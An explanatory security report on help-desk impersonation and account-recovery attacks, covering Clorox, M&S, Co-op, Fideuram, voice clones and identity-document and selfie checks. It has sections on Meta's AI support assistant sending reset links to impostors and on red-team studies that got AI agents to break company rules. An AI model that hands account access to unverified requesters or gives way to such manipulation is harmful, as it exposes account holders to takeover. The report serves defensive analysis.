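Following the fallback might not have kept this caller out, since both facts are easy to find. The email to the employee would also have gone to a mailbox that the caller could now open. The email to the manager was the best part of the procedure, because an attentive manager might have asked the employee in person. But it would have arrived after the reset, so it could only have shortened the intrusion.

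Infosecurity Magazine's *Clorox Sues IT Service Provider Cognizant for Causing 2023 Cyber-Attack* reports that the attack cost Clorox $49 million by the end of 2023 and that the company had trouble supplying shops for weeks. Clorox is seeking $380 million plus punitive damages from Cognizant.

Cognizant answers that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably. It also blames Clorox's own security team, as Cyber Daily reports in *Cognizant calls Clorox's cyber team 'inept', accuses it of shifting blame* (2025). Clorox selected the transcripts, and the dispute is mainly about who pays. Clorox arguably made mistakes of its own if two password resets could put its whole network at risk. There is less dispute about whether the attack needed AI, since Clorox itself alleges that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy".

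### M&S and Co-op

In April 2025 hackers attacked the British retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op within days of each other. Executives from both companies gave evidence to a committee of MPs on 8 July. Archie Norman, the chairman of M&S, described a sophisticated impersonation by someone who had a real person's details, and said the attackers got in partly through a third party. Rob Elsey, Co-op's technology chief, said the attacker had posed as a colleague, answered security questions and got the account reset.

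Co-op's case is more worrying than Clorox's in one respect, because the impostor, by Elsey's account, correctly answered the help desk's questions. The Clorox agents apparently skipped the check, which an employer can fix with training and supervision.

M&S stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and estimated that the attack would reduce its operating profit by £300 million, before insurance and savings. Attackers stole the personal data of 6.5 million Co-op members, and the company put its lost sales at £206 million. Much of what happened on the phone is still unclear, including the role of Tata Consultancy Services, which ran the M&S service desk. Tata said the attackers had not compromised its systems or users. M&S later moved the service desk contract elsewhere, and both M&S and Tata denied that the change was connected to the attack.

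Neither retailer has reported that the attackers used a synthetic voice. The attackers didn't need to clone an employee's voice, because a help desk agent who doesn't know that voice can't tell that the caller's is different.

### €95 million at Fideuram

A cloned voice becomes useful to an attacker when the listener knows the person being imitated. An attacker appears to have used one this way at Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. The case involved a fraudulent payment rather than a login reset, but it shows how confirmation by phone and message can fail.

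On 23 February 2026 Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message in the name of Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), which draws on a seizure order from a Milan court, reports that the message came from a different number than the one Molesini had for Messina. The sender asked for urgent, secret transfers for a foreign deal. *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (Il Post, 2026) reports that he also claimed technical problems kept Intesa from acting itself. Downgrade attacks use the same excuse, and here the sender used it to explain why the payments could not take the usual route.

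Someone then phoned Molesini, claiming to be Paolo Nastasi, a senior lawyer at A&O Shearman. Molesini knew Nastasi personally and thought he recognised the voice. Emails followed with account details, a power of attorney and payment instructions on the firm's letterhead.

Molesini needed his finance department to send the money, so a second person could have stopped the fraud. But Williams reports that the head of finance had already received a WhatsApp message from a fake chief executive, telling him to expect an urgent and confidential request from Molesini, and the request he then received matched that description.

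Two people agreed to the payments, and each had a confirmation, but all the confirmations came from the fraudsters, through messages and calls they had started. A call to the number Molesini already had for Messina would have exposed the fraud, but the first €4.98 million left the same day. Ten more transfers followed over the next two days, until a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money raised the alarm.

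The court order puts the total at €95.18 million. Fideuram got back €42.565 million from Hong Kong, and €13.1 million is blocked in Portugal, which leaves about €39.5 million missing. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) gives about €53 million recovered and €36 million missing, but those figures fall about €6 million short of the total, so the court's are more reliable. Milan prosecutors have one suspect, whose name may be false, according to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026). Molesini, who is not under investigation, resigned in March.

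The evidence that AI produced the lawyer's voice is decent but second-hand. It comes from two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters and from the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, which broke the story on 25 September. Neither Reuters nor Il Post cites a recording or a forensic test, and Williams' account of the court order describes the caller only as an impostor using a real lawyer's name. The caller could have been a good mimic, but cloning software seems more likely because Molesini knew Nastasi.

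An attempt to impersonate Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, failed in 2024. A Ferrari executive got WhatsApp messages in Vigna's name from an unfamiliar number, and then a call in what sounded like Vigna's voice. According to Bloomberg, the executive asked the caller which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

### Can people hear the difference?

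Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), played people real recordings and commercial clones of the same speakers. Listeners recognised a synthetic voice as synthetic only about 60% of the time, a little better than chance. They judged a real voice and its clone to be the same speaker about 80% of the time.

Nadine Lavan and colleagues got a similar result in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025). Their listeners judged 58% of cloned voices and 62% of genuine voices to be human. An agent who judges voices about as well as those listeners learns almost nothing by deciding that a caller sounds real, because he would decide the same nearly as often about a clone. His judgement raises the odds that the voice is genuine by a factor of 0.62/0.58, or about 1.07.

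These tests could overstate or understate how well a help-desk agent would detect a cloned voice. The listeners knew that some voices were fake and heard clean recordings, while an agent isn't looking for a fake and hears a compressed signal. But a live caller has to respond, and an odd delay or a strange answer can reveal that the caller is software. Cloning has also improved since 2025, so listeners would probably do worse today. An agent who judged callers by ear would also turn away many real colleagues, because listeners in the 2026 study mentioned earlier mistook more than a third of the genuine clips for fakes.

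### What AI adds to the calls

Voice cloning matters less at a large help desk than at a small one. A contractor's agent who takes calls from 20,000 strangers doesn't know any of their voices, while a technician at a firm of 80 people might know everyone's, as might an executive's assistant. Recognizing a caller's voice used to protect them, usually without anyone thinking of it as a check, but it has become unreliable. Voiceprint software on a help-desk line has the same problem.

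The bigger change for large desks is that AI helps criminals overcome language barriers. Scattered Spider's members had an advantage over other criminals because they sounded like the colleagues they imitated. A gang whose members speak poor English can now use software that speaks it in any accent, or that converts a caller's voice as he talks. Companies in Italy or Japan have had some protection because few foreign criminals could hold a convincing conversation in their languages, but they can expect to lose it.

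Criminals were still paying for human callers in early 2026. In February the security company Dataminr reported that a group linked to Scattered Spider was offering women $500 to $1,000 a call to phone help desks. The group would have had little reason to pay that much if software had been as good at the job, but this is one group's offer, and models have improved a good deal since.

If software replaces human callers, each call will cost far less, so attackers will be able to try companies that weren't worth a human caller's time. A help desk that keeps good records can spot fifty calls about the same employee, but its records won't show that the same software called fifty different companies once each.

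It is hard to say how often attackers now use cloned voices on help desks. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 security leaders, 62% reported that their organisation had faced a deepfake attack in the previous year. Such surveys miss cloned voices that nobody detected, and may include convincing human callers whom security leaders mistook for AI. The figure also includes attempts, most of which may have failed. It is fair evidence that security leaders are worried, but it doesn't reliably show how often attackers use cloned voices.

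### Calling back

The simplest defence is for the agent to end the call and dial the number on the employee's record. The caller's voice then no longer matters, because an impostor with a perfect clone of Daniel's voice won't answer Daniel's phone. Calling back would probably have worked at Fideuram too.

Calling back the number on file fails if the account holder has lost their phone, which is a common reason for calling the help desk. It also fails after a SIM swap, or if the agent agrees to dial a number that the caller supplies. A harder problem is that the help desk often maintains the numbers itself. An impostor can phone on Monday to change the number and on Thursday to request the reset, and the agent will then call the impostor back. Changing a phone number therefore needs as strict a check as a reset does, and an agent shouldn't rely on a number that changed in the past few weeks.

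### Asking the manager

A manager can also confirm that an employee really needs a reset. This is a much stronger check than asking the caller for the manager's name, which an impostor could look up. The manager may know that the employee is on holiday, or be able to see them across the room.

But the manager is also one of the few people at work who know Daniel's voice, so a voice clone that would be no help with the agent could fool her. An impostor might call her first and say, "I've dropped my phone in the sea, and the help desk will ask you to approve something." The agent's request would then match what she had been told, as it did for the head of finance at Fideuram. A video call can be faked too. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong grew suspicious of a message about a secret transaction, but then joined a video conference in which a fake finance chief approved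 it. Arup lost about $25 million.

A busy manager who gets several reset requests a week may approve them all without checking. Manager approval works best if the manager has to contact the employee herself, through a channel she already uses, and then approve the reset by logging in with her own passkey. If she could approve it by email or phone, the help desk agent would have to verify her identity too.

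### A request on a registered device

If Daniel still has a working laptop or a second phone registered with the company, the agent can send a request to it and wait for him to approve it with his fingerprint or PIN. As with approval in a bank's app, an impostor's best chance is to phone Daniel and talk him into approving.

The check doesn't work for employees who have lost all their devices, but it still reduces the number of callers that agents have to examine closely. Suppose a desk gets calls from 1,000 genuine employees and ten impostors. If 700 of the employees can approve on a device and all the impostors say they can't, agents are left with 310 callers, of whom one in 31 is an impostor, instead of 1,010 callers with one impostor in 101. A thorough half-hour check would take 155 hours for this group, compared with 505 hours for everyone. The half hour could be spent checking the employee's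 identity document and face, which has weaknesses of its own, or having a colleague meet the person at an office.

### No resets during the call

A company can also forbid help desk agents to complete any reset while the caller is on the line. The agent takes the request and hangs up, the company warns the employee through every contact address it has, and someone else completes the reset later. This prevents the impostor from using his most effective tactic, pressuring one person in a single conversation, and gives the real employee time to object.

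The rule takes up working time. If an employee loses four hours at each reset, a company with 10,000 resets a year loses 40,000 hours, roughly the working time of 20 to 25 people. Few companies would accept that for everybody. If the rule covered only the 2% of staff with administrator rights or the power to move money, the loss would be 800 hours. Attackers used accounts like these to do the damage in the cases above. After the attacks on the retailers, the NCSC likewise told organisations to review how their help desks verify staff before resetting a password, especially for accounts with high privileges.

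Help desks tend to break the rule when a senior person is in a hurry. If a desk makes an exception for an executive who has a board meeting in ten minutes, impostors will use the same excuse. A desk can have an emergency route, but that route needs a stricter check than the ordinary one, such as requiring two named colleagues to approve the reset with their own passkeys.

Any of these rules works better when the agent can't skip it. Clorox had its procedure in writing and says Cognizant repeatedly assured it that agents were following it. The reset software could refuse to act until it receives approval from the registered device or the manager's login. Agents then couldn't grant a reset on their own, however persuasive the caller or long the queue. This would also protect against agents who take bribes. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid some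 of its overseas support staff to copy customers' data, and estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million.

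## AI support assistants that can change an account

An employer worried about persuadable help-desk agents could replace them with software. Some companies already have AI assistants that can reset passwords for locked-out customers. An impostor can use one by typing, without a cloned voice or face. In spring 2026 attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through such an assistant.

### Instagram's recovery tool

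Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had a poor record of helping people who lost their accounts. NAAG's *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024), from a group of US state attorneys general, quotes a business owner who had tried every channel and got no reply. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta admitted that its support had not always met expectations and announced a test of an AI assistant. It released the assistant widely in March 2026. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would reply in under five seconds and could act on requests, and began offering it to some people in the US and Canada who couldn't log in.

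On 5 June Meta wrote to state regulators about a fault in High Touch Support, an AI-assisted account recovery tool. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that a locked-out user could ask the tool to email a password reset link. The system should have checked that the address the user gave matched the one on the account, but it didn't. An impostor could therefore name someone else's account, give his own email address and receive the link. If the account had no two-factor authentication, he could then log in.

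The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give 17 April as the date of the breach and 31 May as the date Meta discovered it. Attackers may have started earlier, since GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts* reports that they found the bug in March.

Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people. It counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta calls the figure an upper bound because some of the people who entered these accounts may have been the real owners.

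The New York Times' *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) gives a larger figure, from internal Meta documents. The additional 14,000 or so accounts could be ones whose passwords the attackers reset but which two-factor authentication kept them out of. However, Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, reports that thousands of users beyond the 20,000 lost their user names or temporarily lost control of their profiles, which doesn't fit well with that explanation.

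Many of the attackers wanted short user names, which collectors buy. Others defaced prominent accounts, including that of a senior US Space Force official. The internal documents list the Obama White House account as affected, but Meta confirmed only that it was hacked and denied that the hackers used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

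### A code sent to the wrong mailbox

The attackers had to pass what looked like a security check. *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) describes a video in which the assistant sends a verification code to the attacker's email address. The attacker copies the code into the chat, and the assistant shows him a button for choosing a new password. Franceschi-Bicchierai confirmed that the mailbox in the video had received the code.

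The code proved that the person in the chat could read the mailbox he had just named, but nothing connected that mailbox to the account.

The attacker in the video also disguised his location. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) infers that Meta was using location to verify ownership, and Meta had written in December that its systems recognised familiar devices and places. Meta's letter does not mention location, so it is unclear how much location counted towards verification. Disguising it may only have kept the request from looking suspicious.

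### A bug, a prompt injection or a confused deputy

Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a bug in "a separate code path" caused the failure to compare addresses. Outside commentators have mostly blamed the AI, or the power Meta gave it.

The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* calls the attack a prompt injection, in which text makes a language model act against its developer's wishes. The model receives the developer's instructions and the user's message as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

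The Decoder also cites the security blog The CyberSec Guru, which called the assistant a confused deputy. The computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced this term in 1988 for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who doesn't have it. In his example, a program had permission to write in a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics. A user without that permission told the program to save some output under the name of a billing file there, and it overwrote the billing records.

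| Explanation | What failed | Repair it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in separate code | The comparison of two email addresses | Add the comparison and relaunch the tool |
| Prompt injection | The model's judgement of the request | Train the model to refuse, and filter messages |
| Confused deputy | The assistant's authority over accounts that the user hadn't proved were his | Tie each action to what the user has proved, in every tool |

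The prompt injection explanation has the least support. It would fit if Meta had told the model to reject unfamiliar addresses and attackers had persuaded it to ignore that rule, but nobody has published evidence of this. By all accounts, the attackers plainly asked for a normal service. Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thought the attack hardly qualified and blamed the decision to give a support bot so much power. Even a model that could not be tricked could have sent the same links, because it may never have seen the address on file.

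Meta's explanation is compatible with the confused deputy account. The immediate fault was the missing comparison, which mattered because the assistant had authority over other people's accounts. Meta's wording leaves open whether the design was sound. If the tool functioned as intended, Meta intended it to pass on an email address typed by someone it had not identified, and relied on a single check elsewhere to catch impostors.

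Meta says it will add the comparison before it relaunches the tool, and that it is reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms. The review matters more, because the same mistake could exist wherever an assistant can act on an account. According to the Times, Meta paused one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, but left its other AI support products running.

The repair also means the assistant can't help someone who has lost both her password and her old mailbox, because the assistant now rejects every new address, even one offered for a good reason. With the comparison in place, it does roughly what an ordinary "forgot your password?" page does.

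### Reports of faked selfies and beaten two-factor logins

Several outlets reported that attackers also got past a selfie check by turning victims' public photographs into AI-generated videos. Meta had added such a check, an optional selfie video, to account recovery in 2025. The Decoder attributes the claim to The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026), which relied on images posted on X. MacRumors repeated the claim without naming a source, and it also appears in OffSeq's *Instagram users locked out after Meta AI abused to steal accounts*, a machine-written summary of another outlet's story.

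So the number of reports does little to strengthen the claim. Meta does not mention selfies in its letter, and the attacker in the published video did not need one. The method is plausible, because faked video can defeat some face checks, and a few attackers may have used it, but the Instagram case is not good evidence that it works.

Reports also conflict about whether the attack bypassed two-factor authentication. The CyberSec Guru and The Decoder wrote that it did. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), as corrected on 10 June, says attackers requested password resets on accounts with two-factor authentication but did not get in. This agrees with Meta's letter. The tool reset the password but left the second factor in place, whereas support staff at many of the 71 websites tested in 2022 removed the second factor for anyone who wrote from the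 account's email address.

The hackers who released the video had no reason to protect Meta's reputation, but they also admitted that their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, Krebs on Security (2026) reports. IBTimes UK's *Instagram Hackers Bypass Two-Factor Authentication Using AI Video Generators* contradicts its headline by quoting a researcher of underground markets who wrote that the exploit worked on accounts without that protection.

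The best evidence that the attack also worked on accounts with two-factor authentication comes from Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee. According to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, she said that someone had taken over a secondary account of hers that had two-factor authentication turned on. She is a credible source on her own settings, but the takeover happened after Meta had announced its fix, when hackers were advertising other methods, so it may have had a different cause. Meta's total can't settle the question, because Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication.

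It is also unclear whether the fix worked immediately. Meta told regulators that it switched off the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled every outstanding link on 31 May. Hackers on Telegram claimed that Meta had only hidden a button, and some users reported takeovers as late as 2 June. Meta's letter deserves more weight, since a false statement to regulators could bring penalties, while people who sell stolen accounts benefit if buyers believe the method still works.

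### Where the authority check belongs

Suppose Ruth's bank, from the earlier examples, installs a support assistant. Her request for a reset link goes through four steps:

1. She types that she can't log in. A program sends her message to a language model, together with the bank's instructions and a list of tools the model may use.
2. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in its details, such as the account and the address for the link.
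3. An ordinary program reads the request and passes it to the bank's account system.
4. The account system sends the link.

The program in step 3 usually connects to the account system with the bank's own credentials, which work for every customer's account. The account system therefore receives a request from a trusted program whether the person in the chat is Ruth or an impostor. Step 3 or 4 has to include a check of what this visitor has proved about who they are.

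The bank could instead add a rule to the instructions in step 1 telling the model to send links only to the address on file. That makes a bad request less likely, but an impostor can keep trying. If the model breaks the rule once in 1,000 conversations and the attempts are independent, an impostor who opens 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the account system itself compares the addresses, it rejects any request to send a link to a different address, regardless of why the model made it.

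A safer design gives the model a tool that accepts only an account name and has the account system look up the address. An impostor might still get the assistant to send Ruth an unwanted link, but he couldn't direct the link to himself. Similarly, once a customer has logged in, the program should take her identity from the login and ignore any account name typed in the chat. Otherwise, she could get somebody else's balance by asking the assistant for it.

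Meta had published similar advice in October 2025, called the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an AI agent should not act without supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check, if it reads untrusted input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate with the outside. An assistant that takes messages from unidentified strangers and sends links that open private accounts meets all three conditions.

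Code can enforce a rule only if the bank has stored information to check a request against. If Ruth has lost access to both her phone and her mailbox, the bank can't use either to verify her, and someone has to judge whether she is who she claims to be. The assistant can still record her request, explain what evidence she needs, start a waiting period, and send warnings to her old contact details. It should not be able to shorten the wait or decide the outcome.

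### Tests of AI agents under pressure

In 2025 several groups tested how well AI agents keep to a company's rules when a user tries to get around them. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, by Itay Nakash and colleagues at IBM, describes tests on a simulated airline help desk. The researchers' attack software studied the airline's policy before talking to the agent, and it got something the policy forbade in about 70% of attempts. Generic tactics such as emotional pleading worked less often. Simple defences based on better instructions helped, but many attacks still succeeded.

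Andy Zou and colleagues ran a much larger public competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, in 44 settings that went well beyond customer service. About 3% of the attempts, more than 60,000, succeeded. In a follow-up test, attackers could get nearly every agent to break most of its rules within 10 to 100 tries. A low success rate per attempt therefore offers little protection unless the service limits the number of attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much more resistant.

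In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, tested whether AI agents would protect confidential data. Without instructions to protect it, the agents almost never refused a request for it. Adding instructions increased refusals but often made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, much as a stricter identity check turns away more genuine customers.

None of these tests measured account recovery, and the models are now more than a year old. Developers have since trained models to resist manipulation, so current rates are probably lower. The IBM figure also depends on how the researchers built the scenarios. In all three tests, though, the rules were mainly instructions to the model. An airline would not have lost money to a persuaded agent if its booking system had refused forbidden refunds.

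### Would a human agent have done better?

The Next Web argues that a human would have verified the requester's identity before changing the account. But the help-desk agents in the Clorox lawsuit transcripts allegedly didn't, and neither did many of the carriers' staff in the SIM swap study. A researcher quoted by Krebs on Security describes AI bots as just as eager to help as human support staff and just as easy to trick.

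AI support assistants have some advantages over human staff. They don't fear angry executives, get tired at the end of a shift or take bribes. They can also check every earlier attempt to get into an account, if the company connects its records.

Anyone who finds an error in an AI assistant's software can exploit it in the same way. Human agents vary, so an impostor who gets past a careless one may reach a careful one on the next call. In TechRound's *Hackers Tricked Instagram’s AI To Leak Your Log In Details*, Tomas Stamulis, security chief at the software company Surfshark, says a human might eventually notice something wrong, while an AI carries on with the conversation.

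Software can also respond to every impostor who contacts it. If attackers took over all 20,225 accounts in the 45 days from 17 April to 31 May, they averaged about 450 a day. If each takeover had required a ten-minute phone call, the attackers would have spent about 3,400 hours talking to human agents, many of whom would have had a chance to become suspicious.

Meta took about six weeks to find this flaw, although in its March announcement it had described an AI system that stopped a takeover by connecting a new location, a changed password and profile edits. Meta could have caught the attack much earlier with a program that compared each reset link's destination with the address on the account and raised an alarm at the first mismatch.

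Meta says it disabled the tool and cancelled the links the same day it found the problem, whereas retraining thousands of help desk contractors would have taken weeks. If a repair turns out to be incomplete, a company can also limit the damage by quickly switching the assistant off again.

Switching off the assistant leaves victims needing another source of help. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that people who had lost their accounts found no way to reach a human. Wong recovered her account in five to ten minutes, according to Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness*. For others, the AI that had given the impostor access was sometimes the only support available, and MacRumors reports that some could not get it to return their accounts.

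## Proving identity again with a document and a face

When a customer has lost access to both her phone and her email, a support agent or AI assistant can only check facts that an impostor could look up. Many firms now ask her to photograph an identity document and film her face, as she may have done when she opened the account. Software checks the photo and video, so an impostor has no agent to persuade, but AI can generate images of both the document and the face.

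### From a photographed licence to a new passkey

Suppose Ruth's bank had used this method after she left her phone on the train. On her sister's phone, she would have gone through five steps:

1. Document capture: she photographs her driving licence with the live camera, because the software refuses stored files.
2. Authenticity check: the software compares the licence's layout and security features with those of genuine licences, and the printed text with the barcode.
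3. Liveness detection: she films her face, and the software looks for signs of a mask, a screen or synthetic video.
4. Face comparison: the software scores how closely her face matches the portrait on the licence.
5. Link to the account: the bank compares the name and date of birth on the licence with its records, then lets her create a passkey.

An impostor can use a presentation attack or an injection attack to submit a fake licence at step 1 and a fake face at step 3.

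The face comparison can be beaten without a deepfake, because the applicant supplies both pictures. An impostor can forge a licence with Ruth's details and his own photograph, then film his own face. The video shows a live person who matches the portrait, so only the check on the licence's authenticity can stop him. If he has Ruth's real licence instead, the document passes and he has to fake her face.

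Forged documents are easier to get than they used to be. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a research survey, reports that AI-generated documents have passed automated checks, and that one seller pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them.

### When recovery inherits the login's problem

A bank might stop using selfie checks for large transfers after learning that fake video can pass them. If it still accepts a selfie for account recovery, an impostor can claim to be a customer who lost a phone, pass the check with the same fake video, and register his own passkey. He then controls the whole account, whereas fooling the transfer check would have let him make one transfer.

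A face check also matters more at recovery than at login. NIST allows a face at login only together with a physical device, so a fake face alone is not enough to log in. At recovery, the customer has lost that device. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, names account recovery and remote account opening as the places where liveness detection is the only barrier to identity theft.

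The bank can reduce this problem if it kept the video Ruth made when she enrolled. It can then compare the new video with the old one as well as with the licence, so a forged licence with the impostor's photograph no longer works. He also has to fake Ruth's face. If 10% of forged licences and 7% of fake faces got through, and the two were independent, he would succeed 0.7% of the time instead of 10%. The stored video helps much less against someone who has her real licence, since he needs only the fake face either way.

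A stored picture can also help to expose a deepfake. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that measures how far the face in each frame of a video differs from a picture of the same person that is assumed to be genuine. In a deepfake, that difference tends to fluctuate between frames. On videos from a collection that it had not trained on, the detector beat an earlier one by 21.5 percentage points, though part of the gain came from a better face-recognition network. The assumption that the picture is genuine probably holds for one from enrolment, but the portrait on a licence that the applicant has just supplied may be as false as the video.

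The bank can also avoid the problem by accepting the new video only from a device it already knows. If Ruth still has a tablet that she registered, the tablet can prove its identity with a stored key. The face check then only has to show that Ruth, not a thief, is holding the tablet. A borrowed phone gives the bank less assurance. Its manufacturer may vouch that it is a real, unmodified phone, which makes injection harder, but not that it belongs to Ruth.

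### What NIST's limits cover

NIST sets performance limits for face checks at login and for the document and face checks in identity proofing. The proofing limits are mostly stricter.

| Measure | Login | Identity proofing |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers accepted (false match) | 1 in 10,000 or better | 1 in 10,000 or better |
| Genuine users rejected (false non-match) | Below 5%, recommended | 1% or better |
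| Fakes shown to the camera and accepted | Below 7%, recommended | Below 7%, required |
| Forged documents accepted | No document check | 10% or less |
| Genuine documents rejected | No document check | 10% or less |

The false-match figure covers only strangers who make no effort to pass as the account holder, so the relevant limit for a prepared impostor is 7%, or 10% if he forges the document.

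Neither limit covers injected video. Laboratories measure the 7% under an international standard for presentation attacks, and *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) points out that injection through a virtual camera falls outside that standard. A product can therefore meet the limit without being tested against injection.

To counter injection, Temoshok and colleagues require a service to look for signs of a virtual camera, test its detection software on known forgeries, record how many it misses, and report that number to clients who ask. They set no maximum rate for missed forgeries. They also recommend that people review some of the automatic decisions. In a video call, the employee must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of her face. NIST doesn't treat AI as a separate kind of threat, so these rules apply however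 an attacker makes the forgery.

### How commercial products did in independent tests

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested the main steps separately. Face comparison did best, as the results for 16 products in the opening section suggest. But when the testers compared volunteers with strangers from similar demographic groups, the median product's false matches rose 11-fold, according to Biometric Update. With that increase, a product that accepts 1 stranger in 10,000 would accept about 1 in 900. Only seven of the 16 products had an acceptable false match rate in this comparison. An impostor can choose victims of his own age and sex, so the higher rate is more realistic, even before he tries to change his appearance.

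The document checks did far worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes a 2025 test of seven products on identity documents from Maryland and California and on forgeries from a government laboratory. Five of the seven accepted too many forgeries to meet the DHS threshold. One product rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the forgeries. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the forgeries. Only one product combined good security with an acceptable rate of rejecting genuine documents.

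This weakens the whole method, because a bank with no picture from enrolment relies on the worst-performing step to stop a forged licence.

Liveness detection results varied widely. Active systems ask the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive ones only analyse the picture. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three of six active products met the department's threshold for stopping attacks, but only one of twelve passive products did. That product, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks, refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. An active product from Idemia accepted 3.3% of attacks, refused 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds.

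An earlier round tested 660 people and more than 1,200 fakes. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, while the worst let through 88% of the photographs and screens that testers held up to it. The median active system recognised genuine users as live only 85% of the time, and errors were about twice as common among people aged 46 and over.

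A service that only just met NIST's proofing limits would reject about 11% of honest customers across the document and face checks. If it also used liveness detection as strict as that median active system's, about a quarter would fail on a first attempt. Many would pass on a second, but the bank would need another way to verify the rest.

### Live face swaps

The government tests used fakes that someone held up to a phone. There is less evidence on fakes that replace the camera's signal. Firc and colleagues recorded six volunteers in 36 genuine sessions and 72 sessions in which software swapped the volunteer's face for someone else's and injected the result. Their prototype prompted users to make random gestures and checked the video for signs of forgery. It accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

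The gestures made attacks easier to detect. When Firc and colleagues gave a detector only the opening seconds, in which the person held still, it rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine session about 88% of the time. With the gestures, that rose to nearly 99%. But one type of gesture made one of the two face-swapping programs harder to detect than holding still did. A service therefore has to keep retesting the gestures it requests as face-swapping software changes.

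Attackers also responded more slowly. Their median time was 3.6 or 4.0 seconds, depending on the program, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine users. The times overlapped so much that speed alone would be a poor test.

The prototype isn't a commercial product, and six people are too few to show what a bank should expect. Firc and colleagues also excluded sessions that timed out and didn't record how many there were, so genuine users might fail more often in practice.

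Penn State had earlier announced the first systematic study of commercial services, which tested six leading ones. Firc and colleagues date it to 2022. *When AI Meets Wall Street* reports that the study found the services often checked whether the person on screen made the right movement but paid less attention to where the video came from, so many attacks got through. Some of the six have probably improved since. Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, judged the document-and-selfie checks behind age limits on European adult websites largely ineffective, though such a site may buy a weaker check than a bank would.

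The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined 17 face-swapping tools available between July 2024 and April 2025. According to the tools' documentation, five could work in real time, and three of those could feed a live identity check. The counts were not based on tests, and they are old for this field. They are better evidence that the capability was for sale than that it worked, and the reports of faked selfies in the Instagram attacks are no stronger evidence.

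Companies that sell defences publish counts of the attacks they detect. DuckDuckGoose's *How Deepfakes Bypass Liveness Checks in Real Identity Verification Systems* cites the security company Group-IB, which recorded 8,065 attempts to inject AI-generated faces into one lender's checks between January and August 2025. That is about 33 a day, which shows that criminals consider the method worth trying. The count leaves out attempts that nobody noticed, and it covers loan applications, not account recoveries.

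### Microsoft's version for employers

Microsoft's *World Passkey Day* (2026) announced the general release, on 7 May, of account recovery for Entra ID, the company's login system for organisations. The feature is meant to replace phone calls to the help desk. Suppose Daniel, the employee from the earlier example, loses every device he uses to log in. He gives his account name and says he can't get in, and Entra sends him to an outside company his employer has chosen from five approved providers. That company examines his identity document, checks that he is physically present, and issues a signed digital credential to an app on his phone.

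He then presents the credential to Entra. The system compares the document's photograph with his live face, and the document's first and last names with those on the account. If both match, he receives a Temporary Access Pass, a short-lived code that help-desk agents can also issue, and uses it to set up a new passkey.

This is much better than having an agent ask for a manager's name. An impostor now needs a forged or stolen document and has to get through automated checks, with no agent to persuade. But by default, the only link between the document and the account is that the names match. The credential's signature shows that the approved company issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but if the company accepted a forged licence, it signed the forged details.

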